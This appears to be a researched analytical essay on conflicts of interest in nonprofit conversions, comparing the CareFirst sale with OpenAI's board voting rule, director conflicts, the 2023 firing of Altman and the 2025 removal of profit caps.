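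CareFirst's executives stood to receive more than $68 million under the original terms. Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003) put the figure at $119 million. In January 2001, before CareFirst invited formal bids, its pay consultant drafted a letter suggesting $8.6 million for the chief executive, William Jews. The report lists Jews as a manager, not a director, so recusal from the board's vote would not have addressed the largest conflict. The report's conclusions criticise the board at length but do not mention any recusals.

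CareFirst's directors may have had a personal interest in getting seats on the buyer's board. CareFirst told Trigon, a Virginia insurer that was also bidding, that such seats mattered, and Trigon raised its offer from three seats to five. The regulator found that CareFirst's emphasis on board seats had lowered the price Trigon was initially willing to offer.

Managers and their advisers handled the negotiations. One adviser, the lawyer Isaac Neuberger, had earlier represented CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, against CareFirst in talks over Jews's employment contract. CareFirst was now paying Neuberger while he compared the pay packages the two bidders offered. He also attended a meeting at which Jews and Trigon's chief executive discussed what job Jews would have after a merger. CareFirst's board chairman knew that Neuberger had given Jews some advice, but not that Neuberger was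 meeting Trigon or revising pay terms.

WellPoint first bid $1.2 billion for CareFirst, which told it that the bid was not competitive. Trigon first bid $1.3 billion, and nobody asked it for more, although it was willing to pay more. WellPoint then matched Trigon's price. The regulator concluded that the auction seemed designed to end in a tie, which let CareFirst choose on grounds other than price. Trigon objected to the executives' bonuses and would not make William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, the head of the combined company. WellPoint disliked the bonuses too, but its chief executive testified that it had to accept them to buy CareFirst.

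CareFirst defended choosing WellPoint over Trigon by saying that a sale to Trigon would eliminate jobs, and its chief executive, William Jews, told the board that 2,000 could be lost. The regulator found that analysis by Jews's own staff did not support the number, and that CareFirst worried less about jobs whenever talks with WellPoint stalled. CareFirst also argued that WellPoint offered better protection against a fall in the buyer's share price. That was a legitimate reason, but by early November 2001 CareFirst had judged Trigon's protection acceptable as well.

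The board's law firm suggested paying the bonuses only if the sale price beat a target set before negotiations began, so that the executives would gain by getting more for the foundation. The board declined, and formally approved the bonuses after the price talks ended.

CareFirst's directors had no independent view of the price. They obtained no formal valuation before the bids came in, and afterwards they relied on their investment bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, to say whether the price was fair. The bank would earn $13 million if the deal closed and about $750,000 if it did not. The regulator's own expert noted that such fees are typical and that courts had not ruled them out, but the regulator replied that the board should at least have considered the conflict. The regulator hired another firm, Blackstone, which valued CareFirst at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion.

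Before the ruling, the parties dropped the most criticised bonuses and raised the price to $1.37 billion. The increase roughly equalled the $68 million originally promised to the executives, and WellPoint acknowledged that it would have paid that money for the company. So the foundations had been losing about a dollar for every dollar the executives were promised. The new terms still included "retention" bonuses as large as the severance payments they replaced.

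On March 5, 2003, the commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal. He found that the price was too low, that the retention bonuses broke a 2002 state law, and that CareFirst had failed to show that none of the charity's value would go to its executives. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the executives' pay was reasonable, and Larsen decided that question against CareFirst because the law put the burden of proof on the company.

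Blackstone, an outside adviser, had earlier judged the board much more favourably. In a preliminary report in August 2002, it wrote that the directors appeared to have analysed the offers thoughtfully and thoroughly. The regulator had not yet finished reviewing the auction. Board papers can look careful and still omit a good deal, and it took subpoenas to find out who had been talking to the bidders.

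### Conversion laws and separate foundations

Some early conversions set aside no assets for the community. Georgia's legislature let the state's Blue Cross plan convert this way, and winning an $80 million foundation took a lawsuit and three years, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*. Most states later passed laws on health conversions, many based on a model that the National Association of Attorneys General drafted in 1998.

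Under Maryland's law, the regulator may approve a conversion only if it finds that the deal is in the public interest. It can subpoena witnesses and hire experts at the buyer's expense. It must also consider whether directors, executives and advisers disclosed their conflicts. Including advisers is sensible, since CareFirst's bank and the lawyer for CareFirst's executives influenced the sale as much as most of its directors did.

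States also limited insiders' control over the valuation, to different degrees. The Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 432C* gives the insurance commissioner the final decision on value. Minnesota requires the nonprofit to send the attorney general an independent valuation before entering the deal, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Requirements for Nonprofit Health Coverage Entity Conversion Transactions*. Consumer Reports' *A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* (2020) would require appraisers to be independent of every party. CareFirst's bank, which stood to earn most of its fee only if the deal closed, would have struggled to meet that standard.

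Other rules stop insiders from profiting at all. Maryland's 1998 law barred the charity's officers and directors from receiving any of its assets. Legislators amended the law in 2002 because of the CareFirst bonuses, extending the ban to payments from any source as a result of the deal, except pay for continued work. Larsen reasoned that the amendment was meant to keep executives from pursuing a sale for personal gain. Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion* recommends a similar ban for staff and directors, in a list taken largely from an essay by Daniel Fox and Isenberg, the former California assemblyman.

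California's regulator blocked particular stock awards at Health Net, while a May 2003 Maryland law barred CareFirst from converting at all for five years. The law also replaced CareFirst's board and limited pay. State leaders appointed a nine-member committee to nominate the new Maryland directors, according to the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2003). In 2008 a later commissioner used the pay limits to cut the severance of William Jews, CareFirst's former chief executive, from $18 million to about $9 million, Insurance Journal (2008) reported.

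The foundation that receives the money also needs independence. Health Net organised its own foundation, but Consumer Reports' *Issues Raised When a Nonprofit Proposes to Convert* (2013) advises that the foundation be entirely free of influence from both the old nonprofit and the new company. Independence is easier for a foundation that only invests and gives away money. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to control an AI company, so it needs directors who know the business well, which makes a fully separate board harder to form.

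### How an AI lab differs

Health regulators could stop a deal before it closed, and in Maryland the company bore the burden of proof. Maryland's statute covers only health organisations, so an attorney general reviewing a similar deal at an AI lab would have to rely on general charity law. Under *Oberly*, approval by independent directors shifts the burden of proof to the attorney general. CareFirst's directors might well have counted as independent, since most of the money was going to managers, but they questioned very little.

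Health plans were also easier to value than the OpenAI nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps. Blackstone could compare CareFirst with similar publicly traded insurers and with earlier sales of such companies, but its first estimate still ran from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Within six months, the share prices of comparable insurers fell from about 17 times expected earnings to about 13. Bids and estimates for Health Net ranged from $108 million to $440 million in less than two years.

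Rival bids revealed that the price at Health Net was low, and they could have done the same at CareFirst if anyone had pressed Trigon to bid higher. An AI lab that restructures among its existing holders may have no rival bids to test the price.

Maryland's ban on bonuses would be hard to copy too. CareFirst's executives could give up a bonus and keep their salaries, but a lab's executives may already own equity that gains value when a profit cap is removed, which leaves no new payment for a regulator to block. A lab could still refuse to grant new shares as part of a restructuring. It would have to make people who already hold shares, including executives who negotiate but never vote, either sell them or stay out of the decision.

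## OpenAI's 2019 voting rule and its record to 2023

OpenAI published its rule on directors' votes in March 2019, when it announced its capped-profit company. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's founders had bargained over shares in a proposed for-profit company, and two of them admitted at the time that the prospect of money had affected their judgment.

### The founders bargain over shares

In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Musk warned his co-founder Altman that combining a nonprofit salary with stock in Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman then ran, "muddies the alignment of incentives", according to emails OpenAI (2024) published. Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, but OpenAI began as only a nonprofit.

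By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk asked for most of the equity, and Altman testified in 2026 that an early figure was 90%, DW reported. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, carried messages between him and the others. By September 4 she was telling Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a share of 50% to 60%.

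Musk had given OpenAI most of its money and thought his equity should reflect that. Altman testified that he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever, whose work Musk's proposals undervalued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither argument concerned what the nonprofit should get. On a call that September, Musk said the nonprofit should still exist in some form, but the messages OpenAI has published give no figure for its share.

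The founders were also negotiating over who would control the technology. Musk proposed that investors in a funding round he dominated would appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to 25% once the board had 16 members.

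On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told the other two that they had made a mistake by letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. It is unusual for people to describe their own conflict of interest so exactly. They also offered to give up the equity if that would keep Musk. Musk replied within ten minutes that the discussions were over.

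In his private notes from the same month, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", a question the judge in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI quoted in a January 2026 order, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman testified that the mission had always come before money for him. OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of quoting the notes selectively and printed longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the extracts from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says he and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then create a for-profit without his approval.

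A for-profit company could still have been the right choice even though Brockman wanted to be rich. Musk agreed that OpenAI needed one, and nobody had found a way to raise billions in donations. But all the founders bargaining over the new company expected to own part of it, and in the published emails no disinterested director or outside adviser bargains for the nonprofit. The four founders never agreed on a plan, so the law on conflicted deals was never tested.

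Musk had a further conflict because he ran Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman worried that if they decided to buy the chip company Cerebras, the purchase would go through Tesla, which owed its duty to its own shareholders. In January 2018 Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk had also set conditions for resuming his donations. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk wanted to appoint two more directors to the nonprofit's board and have the other founders commit to staying for two years.

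In November 2017 the others privately considered removing Musk from the board but kept him. He resigned in February 2018 and told staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. Recusal would hardly have worked by then, because OpenAI's research, hiring and fundraising would all have mattered to a competing project.

### The rule of March 2019

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on March 11, 2019, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees with stakes might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI gave the example of decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

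The broad wording "may conflict" would naturally cover negotiating an investor's profit cap or raising it later. In a 2022 text message to Musk, Altman wrote that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. A director with shares who voted on that would be deciding whether to cancel her own.

The rule was narrow in other ways. It restricted only voting, so a director with a stake could still negotiate with investors, draft the proposal and argue for it in the meeting. Judge Gesell had set a stricter standard in 1974, when he told the trustees of Sibley Hospital to take no active part in a decision in which they had a conflict of interest. OpenAI's rule also covered only stakes in the partnership, so a director who ran one of its suppliers or was married to a competitor's founder could vote on everything.

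OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a matter raised a conflict, or how the board would learn what its members owned. It also wrote that it might update how it implemented the structure "as the world changes". The announcement reproduced parts of the paperwork that investors and employees signed, including a provision that kept the nonprofit in control, but it only summarized the voting rule.

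### Eight directors

The board had eight members, of whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were employees. The other five were Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley, Zilis, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

On a board of eight, a minority meant that at most three directors could hold stakes, which left at least five to vote. Five is also the ordinary quorum for a board of that size in Delaware. If three directors with stakes left the room, three votes would carry the decision, but all five others would have to attend, so one absence could stop a payout. If the three stayed and abstained with all five others present, approval would take five votes, so one objection could stop it.

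There is little public evidence about who held stakes on that day. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had a stake, but reports of his testimony do not give the date he received it. Sutskever had expected equity in 2017, and the new company was designed to give equity to employees like him. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he personally had no equity and never had, but he confirmed in court in 2026 that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI in 2019 and may have held a stake as an employee.

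The number of conflicted directors depends on which of these interests count. The figures below assume that Brockman and Sutskever already held stakes and that Y Combinator had already invested.

| Interests that count as a stake | Directors with a stake | Directors left to vote |
|---|---|---|
| A director's own shares (Brockman, Sutskever) | 2 | 6 |
| Also shares held by a director's foundation (Hoffman) | 3 | 5 |
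| Also an interest held through a fund (Altman) | 4 | 4 |
| Also a spouse's shares, if Karnofsky's wife had any | 5 | 3 |

If Altman's interest counts as well as Hoffman's, half the board has a stake, which exceeds the limit. The four remaining directors would also be too few for a quorum. OpenAI might therefore have broken its rule on the day it published it, or been well within it, depending on what it means to "hold" a stake.

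A literal reading favours OpenAI, since a foundation's shares belong to the foundation and a fund's shares to the fund. There is also a sensible case for ignoring trivial interests, because a director with a tiny share of a large fund has little to gain from any one company in it. But the literal reading would let a director put a large holding into a family company and keep voting. The IRS sample policy avoids this by also counting indirect interests.

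Later accounts of the rule differ. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that none of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI may have tightened the rule after 2019, but that is hard to reconcile with Brockman's stake. He was on the board until November 2023 and had been eligible for equity as an employee since 2019. It seems more likely that the report overstated the rule.

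### The votes on creation, Microsoft and share sales

The rule could not have barred anyone from voting to create the partnership, because nobody held a stake in it before it existed. Read literally, the rule left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever free to vote for a structure that could later give them shares. OpenAI's published accounts of the launch do not describe the board's vote, but they show that OpenAI sent Musk an advance copy of the announcement and that his only request was to make explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI offered him equity several times over the years, and he declined.

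The evidence about Microsoft's 2023 investment is better. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zilis testified she voted for the contract, under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk argued at the trial that the other founders "stole the charity" through this deal. Zilis had no reported stake in OpenAI, so she was the kind of director the rule was meant to leave in charge. Wang does not report how Brockman, Sutskever or Altman acted on the contract.

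The rule should have applied to that vote, even though OpenAI could argue that new money served both the mission and the investors. The terms of an investment also determine how much future profit the nonprofit gives away, and a director with shares might accept worse terms for the nonprofit if the deal made those shares more valuable or easier to sell.

Another weakness of the 2019 rule was that it did not cover Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board, because the seat was not a stake in OpenAI's partnership. He had joined that board in 2017 and stayed on OpenAI's until March 2023, so he was a director of both companies when Microsoft first invested in 2019 and when it agreed to the $10 billion investment. Under *Stern* he would have had to disclose the seat and take no part in OpenAI's decision. Neither company appears to have published minutes showing whether he did.

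Employee share sales raised a subtler problem. According to Mathews, OpenAI's venture investors bought their shares through tender offers, in which outsiders offer to buy from existing holders. The buyer pays in such a sale, so the money may not count as a "payout" by the company, but the company still had to agree to the sale. In April 2023 Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company through which employees could own interests in OpenAI, adopted an agreement that barred its members from transferring any part of their interests without its prior consent. If the nonprofit's board took part in giving that consent, employees on the board could be helping to decide when they could sell their own shares.

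The Aestas agreement also shows that employees' financial interests went beyond the value of their shares. By default, a quarter of a member's interest vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. The company could require members to withdraw if neither they nor their relatives still worked for OpenAI. Those members lost whatever had not vested, and had 60 days to sign a general release of claims or lose all their units. An employee on the board could therefore have a personal reason to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive, besides wanting the share price to rise. The federal tax regulation accounts for this kind of dependence by excluding an insider's subordinates from approving that insider's deals.

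For tax purposes, the same agreement treated most interests issued directly to an employee's relative as transfers from the employee. OpenAI's lawyers were therefore able to trace family holdings to the person who had earned them, and a conflict rule could have traced relatives' holdings to directors in the same way.

Zilis described two directors disclosing an interest and not voting, but the decision concerned a contract with the fusion company Helion. Her account is not evidence of how the board handled stakes in OpenAI itself.

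### The cap that rises by 20% a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported a change that would raise the cap on first-round investors' profits by 20% a year starting in 2025. The online note *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects these reports and adds that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change.

A cap that rises 20% a year doubles roughly every four years. If it stood at 100 times in 2025, it would reach about 249 times in 2030 and 619 times in 2035.

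In the earlier example of a $10 million investment that would return $3 billion with no cap, the nonprofit collected $2 billion. If the same payout comes in 2030 under the rising cap, the investor keeps about $2.49 billion and the nonprofit gets $510 million. By 2032 the cap is above 350 times the investment, so the nonprofit gets nothing.

The stake would probably keep growing during those years, but if it was still below its cap in 2025, it would reach the cap only by growing more than 20% a year on average. Few companies grow that fast for long, so the change made the nonprofit's claim less likely to pay anything.

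A disinterested board could still have had good reasons to agree. A fixed multiple becomes less generous the longer an investor waits. A hundredfold return is about 58% a year over ten years, but under 17% a year over thirty. OpenAI had also warned its investors that the wait might be long. Under the Aestas agreement, the company could put all its cash flow into research without owing its members anything. Investors could reasonably ask for compensation for the delay, and a company that needed more of their money had reason to consider such a request.

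First-round investors had already invested on the original terms. Raising the cap on their profits moved part of the nonprofit's possible profits to them, so the nonprofit should have received something in return, such as new investment on good terms. The reports do not identify any such payment. It is hard to think of a clearer case for the 2019 rule, since investors stood to gain directly at the nonprofit's expense. Nobody appears to have disclosed which directors voted for the change, or whether those with stakes abstained.

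It is also impossible to work out what any director gained. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investments. A cap of eight times the investment would reach about 20 times by 2030 if the annual increase also applied to it. That could be worth more to an investor with that cap than the increase from 100 to 249 times was to an early investor, because returns are much more likely to reach a low cap. The reports do not make clear whether employees' caps rose too, which would matter for Brockman and Sutskever.

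### Conflicts that ended in departure or argument

OpenAI wrote its voting rule to guard against directors who might favour investors. But from 2021, the conflicts that led to changes in the board's membership came mostly from directors' ties to other AI companies, and directors usually resolved them by resigning.

Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife and several other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. If he had stayed, he would have had to miss almost any discussion of research plans, products or fundraising, which would have left him little to do as a director. His wife's move also changed the concern about his conflict of interest, from whether he might favour OpenAI's employees to whether he might favour its rival.

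Hoffman resigned in March 2023, citing potential conflicts between his board seat and his investments in AI startups, some of which might build on OpenAI's technology. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, another chatbot developer, the year before. OpenAI had disclosed his foundation's investment in the company four years earlier, and he had stayed on the board throughout, so that charitable holding was apparently less of a problem than his growing set of outside businesses.

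The board took longer to deal with Zilis. She and Musk had twins in 2021 and agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She testified that she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a media outlet told her it was about to publish the story. Brockman recalled first learning of it from media reports. Either way, the board did not know for months that one of its members had children with a former co-chair who had left after a struggle for control.

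The directors then decided that Zilis could remain. Brockman said he trusted her to manage any conflict. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board. But when Musk left in 2018, she had asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the others to keep information flowing, and he had said yes. OpenAI's lawyer argued in 2026 that she did pass information to him.

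Keeping Zilis on the board also had advantages for OpenAI. In October 2022, three months after the disclosure, Altman asked her how to answer a message in which Musk complained about the company. She advised him not to reply immediately, and he showed her a draft that renewed the offer of equity. OpenAI later wrote that she had helped it "navigate Elon's moods". Her relationship with Musk created the conflict but also made her useful, which can make a board slow to act. The board could have reduced the risk by keeping her out of matters involving Musk, but Altman was consulting her on one.

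Musk formed xAI in March 2023, and Zilis left OpenAI's board as he was preparing to launch it. By then he had a company that would benefit directly from OpenAI's plans. It is somewhat unclear when she joined the board, because the trial reports give 2020 but OpenAI listed her as a director in March 2019. Without her, the original board would have had seven members, and at most three directors could still have held financial stakes.

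D'Angelo, by contrast, kept his seat despite a conflict of interest. His company, Quora, launched a chatbot app called Poe, which competed with ChatGPT for users while also offering them OpenAI's models. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had favoured removing D'Angelo from the board or having him recuse himself from some matters.

Partial recusal was a reasonable idea. D'Angelo could have stayed out of discussions of ChatGPT's features and prices while still voting on safety, the chief executive's performance and payouts to investors. But the proposal came from an executive whom D'Angelo was supposed to oversee and who had a stake in OpenAI himself. Removing D'Angelo would have left the board without one of its few members from outside the company. The other non-employee directors were better placed to decide how far his recusal should go.

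### The board in November 2023

These departures weakened the 2019 rule without anyone changing it. Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis all came from outside the company. Will Hurd, a former congressman who had joined in 2021, also left in 2023, to run for president. By November the board had six members: the employees Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the outsiders D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined in 2021.

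On the six-member board of 2023, only two directors could hold financial stakes. If Brockman and Sutskever both did, counting Altman's indirect interest through Y Combinator would have put the board over the limit. In 2019, counting that interest would have affected compliance only if Hoffman's foundation was counted too.

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman lost his board seat. Six months later, Toner gave a fuller explanation on a podcast, complaining among other things that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying he had constantly claimed to be an independent director "with no financial interest in the company".

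The fund was worth $175 million and invested in young AI companies, according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI was not an investor, according to the fund's website. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024. OpenAI said he had owned it without any personal investment or financial interest in it.

Both accounts could be true, because a person can legally own a fund without having any right to its profits. The other directors still needed to know who owned it, because whoever controlled the fund could choose which startups received money under OpenAI's name, and some of those startups might also be OpenAI's customers or suppliers. If Altman had nothing to gain from the fund, he would have lost very little by telling the board.

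Altman's claim to have no stake in OpenAI is similarly ambiguous. He told Musk that he personally had no equity, which is accurate if he meant shares he held directly, but misleading to someone who would have counted an indirect stake through Y Combinator. His private statements to the board are not public, so Toner's account of them rests mainly on her word.

The Startup Fund was only part of the case against Altman. Toner also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She said all four directors had concluded that they could not believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In 2026, former directors testified about a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. The fund gave the directors another reason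 to doubt what they were hearing, but they did not fire him over an undisclosed financial interest.

The firing also raises the question of whether the rule covered the vote to remove Altman. Investors spent the following weekend trying to bring him back, which showed that their interests could conflict with the board's view of the mission. On a broad reading, only directors without stakes should have voted. If Sutskever held shares, that would have left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, one short of the ordinary quorum for a six-member board unless an interested director attended. On a narrower reading, the rule covered only financial decisions, and Sutskever was free to vote. OpenAI had never published a procedure for deciding which reading applied.

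Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. In a later article, Toner and McCauley argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". A more basic problem with the 2019 rule was that it could exclude a director from a vote only if others knew about the stake, and the director who held it had the most reason to stay quiet. Zilis's colleagues could not consider her tie to Musk until she or the press revealed it.

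A board can also learn of directors' interests from staff. In the Sibley Hospital case, the judge ordered that trustees receive a list of the hospital's business with their institutions before every meeting. The Startup Fund carried OpenAI's name, and somebody at the company presumably knew who owned it. If OpenAI had required staff to give directors a similar list of every entity that dealt with the company and who controlled it, the board could have learned of Altman's ownership without waiting for him to disclose it.

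## OpenAI's decision to remove the profit caps, 2023 to 2025

Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023 but did not immediately regain his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Over the next two years, this board and the directors it added agreed to give up the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps.

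### An unpublished conflict policy

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would be added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The law firm WilmerHale had just finished reviewing Altman's firing. It blamed a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, and found that the firing did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances. The published summary of the review does not discuss Altman's personal investments.

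The board also announced that it had strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, but the announcement did not include the policy's text. OpenAI's lawyers cited the stronger policy as a sign of better governance in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to California's attorney general, again without describing its terms. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI-policy advocates, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details.

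In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest and asked for every conflict policy OpenAI had adopted since 2015. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it noted that the new board had set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, and that OpenAI had disclosed no details.

OpenAI had published its 2019 voting rule when it was asking the public to trust a charity that had investors. It did not publish the new policy, so outsiders could no longer tell whether the 2019 rule was still in force or whether a conflicted director had to leave the room. Companies often keep such policies private, and a private policy can work well.

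### Investors' conditions and Altman's possible shares

The board started considering a new structure soon afterwards. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had been working on the question for the past year.

OpenAI raised money in October 2024 at a $157 billion valuation. Its lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and that the investments it did secure were conditional on near-term structural changes. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, later agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on investors' returns.

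These conditions put the nonprofit in a position like that of the Kirby Foundation, which had to sell its shares before a tax deadline, except that OpenAI had agreed to its own deadline. After OpenAI accepted money on those terms, anyone bargaining for the nonprofit would have found it much harder to keep the caps, because SoftBank alone could hold back $20 billion. The conditions also made a low price easier to defend under the price test in *Oberly*, which compares a deal with the charity's next best alternative.

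A disinterested board might well have accepted the funding, since a claim on enormous future profits is worthless if the company cannot afford to compete. But directors with a stake in removing the caps needed to recuse themselves when the board considered the funding terms, because much of the decision had already been made by the final vote in October 2025. In its letter to the attorney general, OpenAI did not identify who approved those terms.

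It was also uncertain whether Altman would receive equity. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing giving him a 7% stake in the restructuring, worth about $11 billion at October's valuation. Altman told employees that reports of a giant stake were untrue. Taylor said that the board had discussed paying him in equity but had not settled on a figure or made a decision.

Those answers left open the possibility of a smaller or later stake. At the 2026 trial, Altman said he was the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity, according to Lopatto (2026). The terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 included no grant to him. But under the IRS sample policy, he would have had to disclose even shares that the board was only discussing giving him. The board could have removed most of the doubt by ruling out any grant to Altman for several years after the restructuring.

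### The plan changes, but the caps still go

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would get shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

The announcement did not mention the profit caps, as Not For Private Gain points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In January 2025 the Financial Times put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which the company was reportedly trying to raise more money.

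In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion, more than three times the reported figure. The board rejected the offer. Taylor testified in 2026 that the directors did not think one person should control the mission (Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He also found it odd that Musk was suing to defend OpenAI's charitable purpose while proposing that for-profit investors acquire the charity.

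The directors had good reason to refuse Musk's bid. A charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder, and Musk owned a competitor that would have benefited from any disruption to OpenAI's fundraising. His bid was also for control, which is usually worth more than a minority stake. But the December plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit too. Rival bids had shown that the price at Health Net was low, and Musk's $97.4 billion bid, though hostile, was a reason to doubt that $30 billion was enough.

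OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the bid was irrelevant because control of OpenAI would not change hands. That was true of the plan they were defending in May, but not of the plan OpenAI had announced by the time the board rejected the bid.

*OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, about a week after the bid, OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover. These rights would also address critics' objections to the nonprofit losing control. They would benefit the directors too, since the nonprofit's board would choose the company's directors. CareFirst's sale had shown that board seats can influence a negotiation even when they bring no shares. Here, though, the directors' interest in staying in charge matched what many of the critics wanted.

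On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it had reached after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also confirmed in the announcement that it would remove the profit caps. In a letter to both attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) noted that it had previously heard only rumours of the removal.

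OpenAI explained that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It thought they no longer made sense with many strong competitors. Competition makes enormous profits less likely, which lowers the value of the nonprofit's claim. But it equally lowers what investors could gain from removing the caps, and they had still made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure. They probably did so partly because ordinary shares are easier to understand and sell. Some investors may also have had caps low enough to matter even in a crowded market, since Altman had mentioned single-digit multiples.

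A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April. It wanted the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit to be properly valued and transferred to independent charities, and cited the conversions of nonprofit health providers in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers replied that California's law on those conversions covered health facilities, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was neither converting nor selling anything.

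According to the same letter, however, the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests in the capped-profit company for shares in the new one. Because it was giving up a valuable asset, it needed a fair price whether or not it kept control.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit had received a capped stake in the capped-profit company in 2019 in exchange for assets. Reuters put that stake at about 2% in 2023. The nonprofit also had the right to everything above all the caps. It exchanged both interests for 26% of OpenAI Group and the warrant. Microsoft, employees and the remaining investors got the other 74%, with no limit on what their shares could earn.

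OpenAI argues that the nonprofit gave up a claim that might not have paid anything for decades, if ever, in exchange for money it can use. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." He later testified that the Foundation could fund work such as Alzheimer's research because it was able to sell its shares.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the nonprofit had been entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. It relied on OpenAI's 2019 forecast of how far its profits could exceed the caps, and on Brockman's statement that all but a fraction of the money would go back to the world. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, called it silly to base estimates on a projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion.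 But he argued that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

A simple model illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Let *C* be the total that investors and employees could collect under their caps, and *V* the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get *V* − *C* if *V* exceeded *C*, and nothing otherwise. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26*V*, so the old terms are better for the nonprofit once *V* exceeds *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so the table assumes that *C* is $1 trillion. It leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake, the warrant and any later dilution.

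| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
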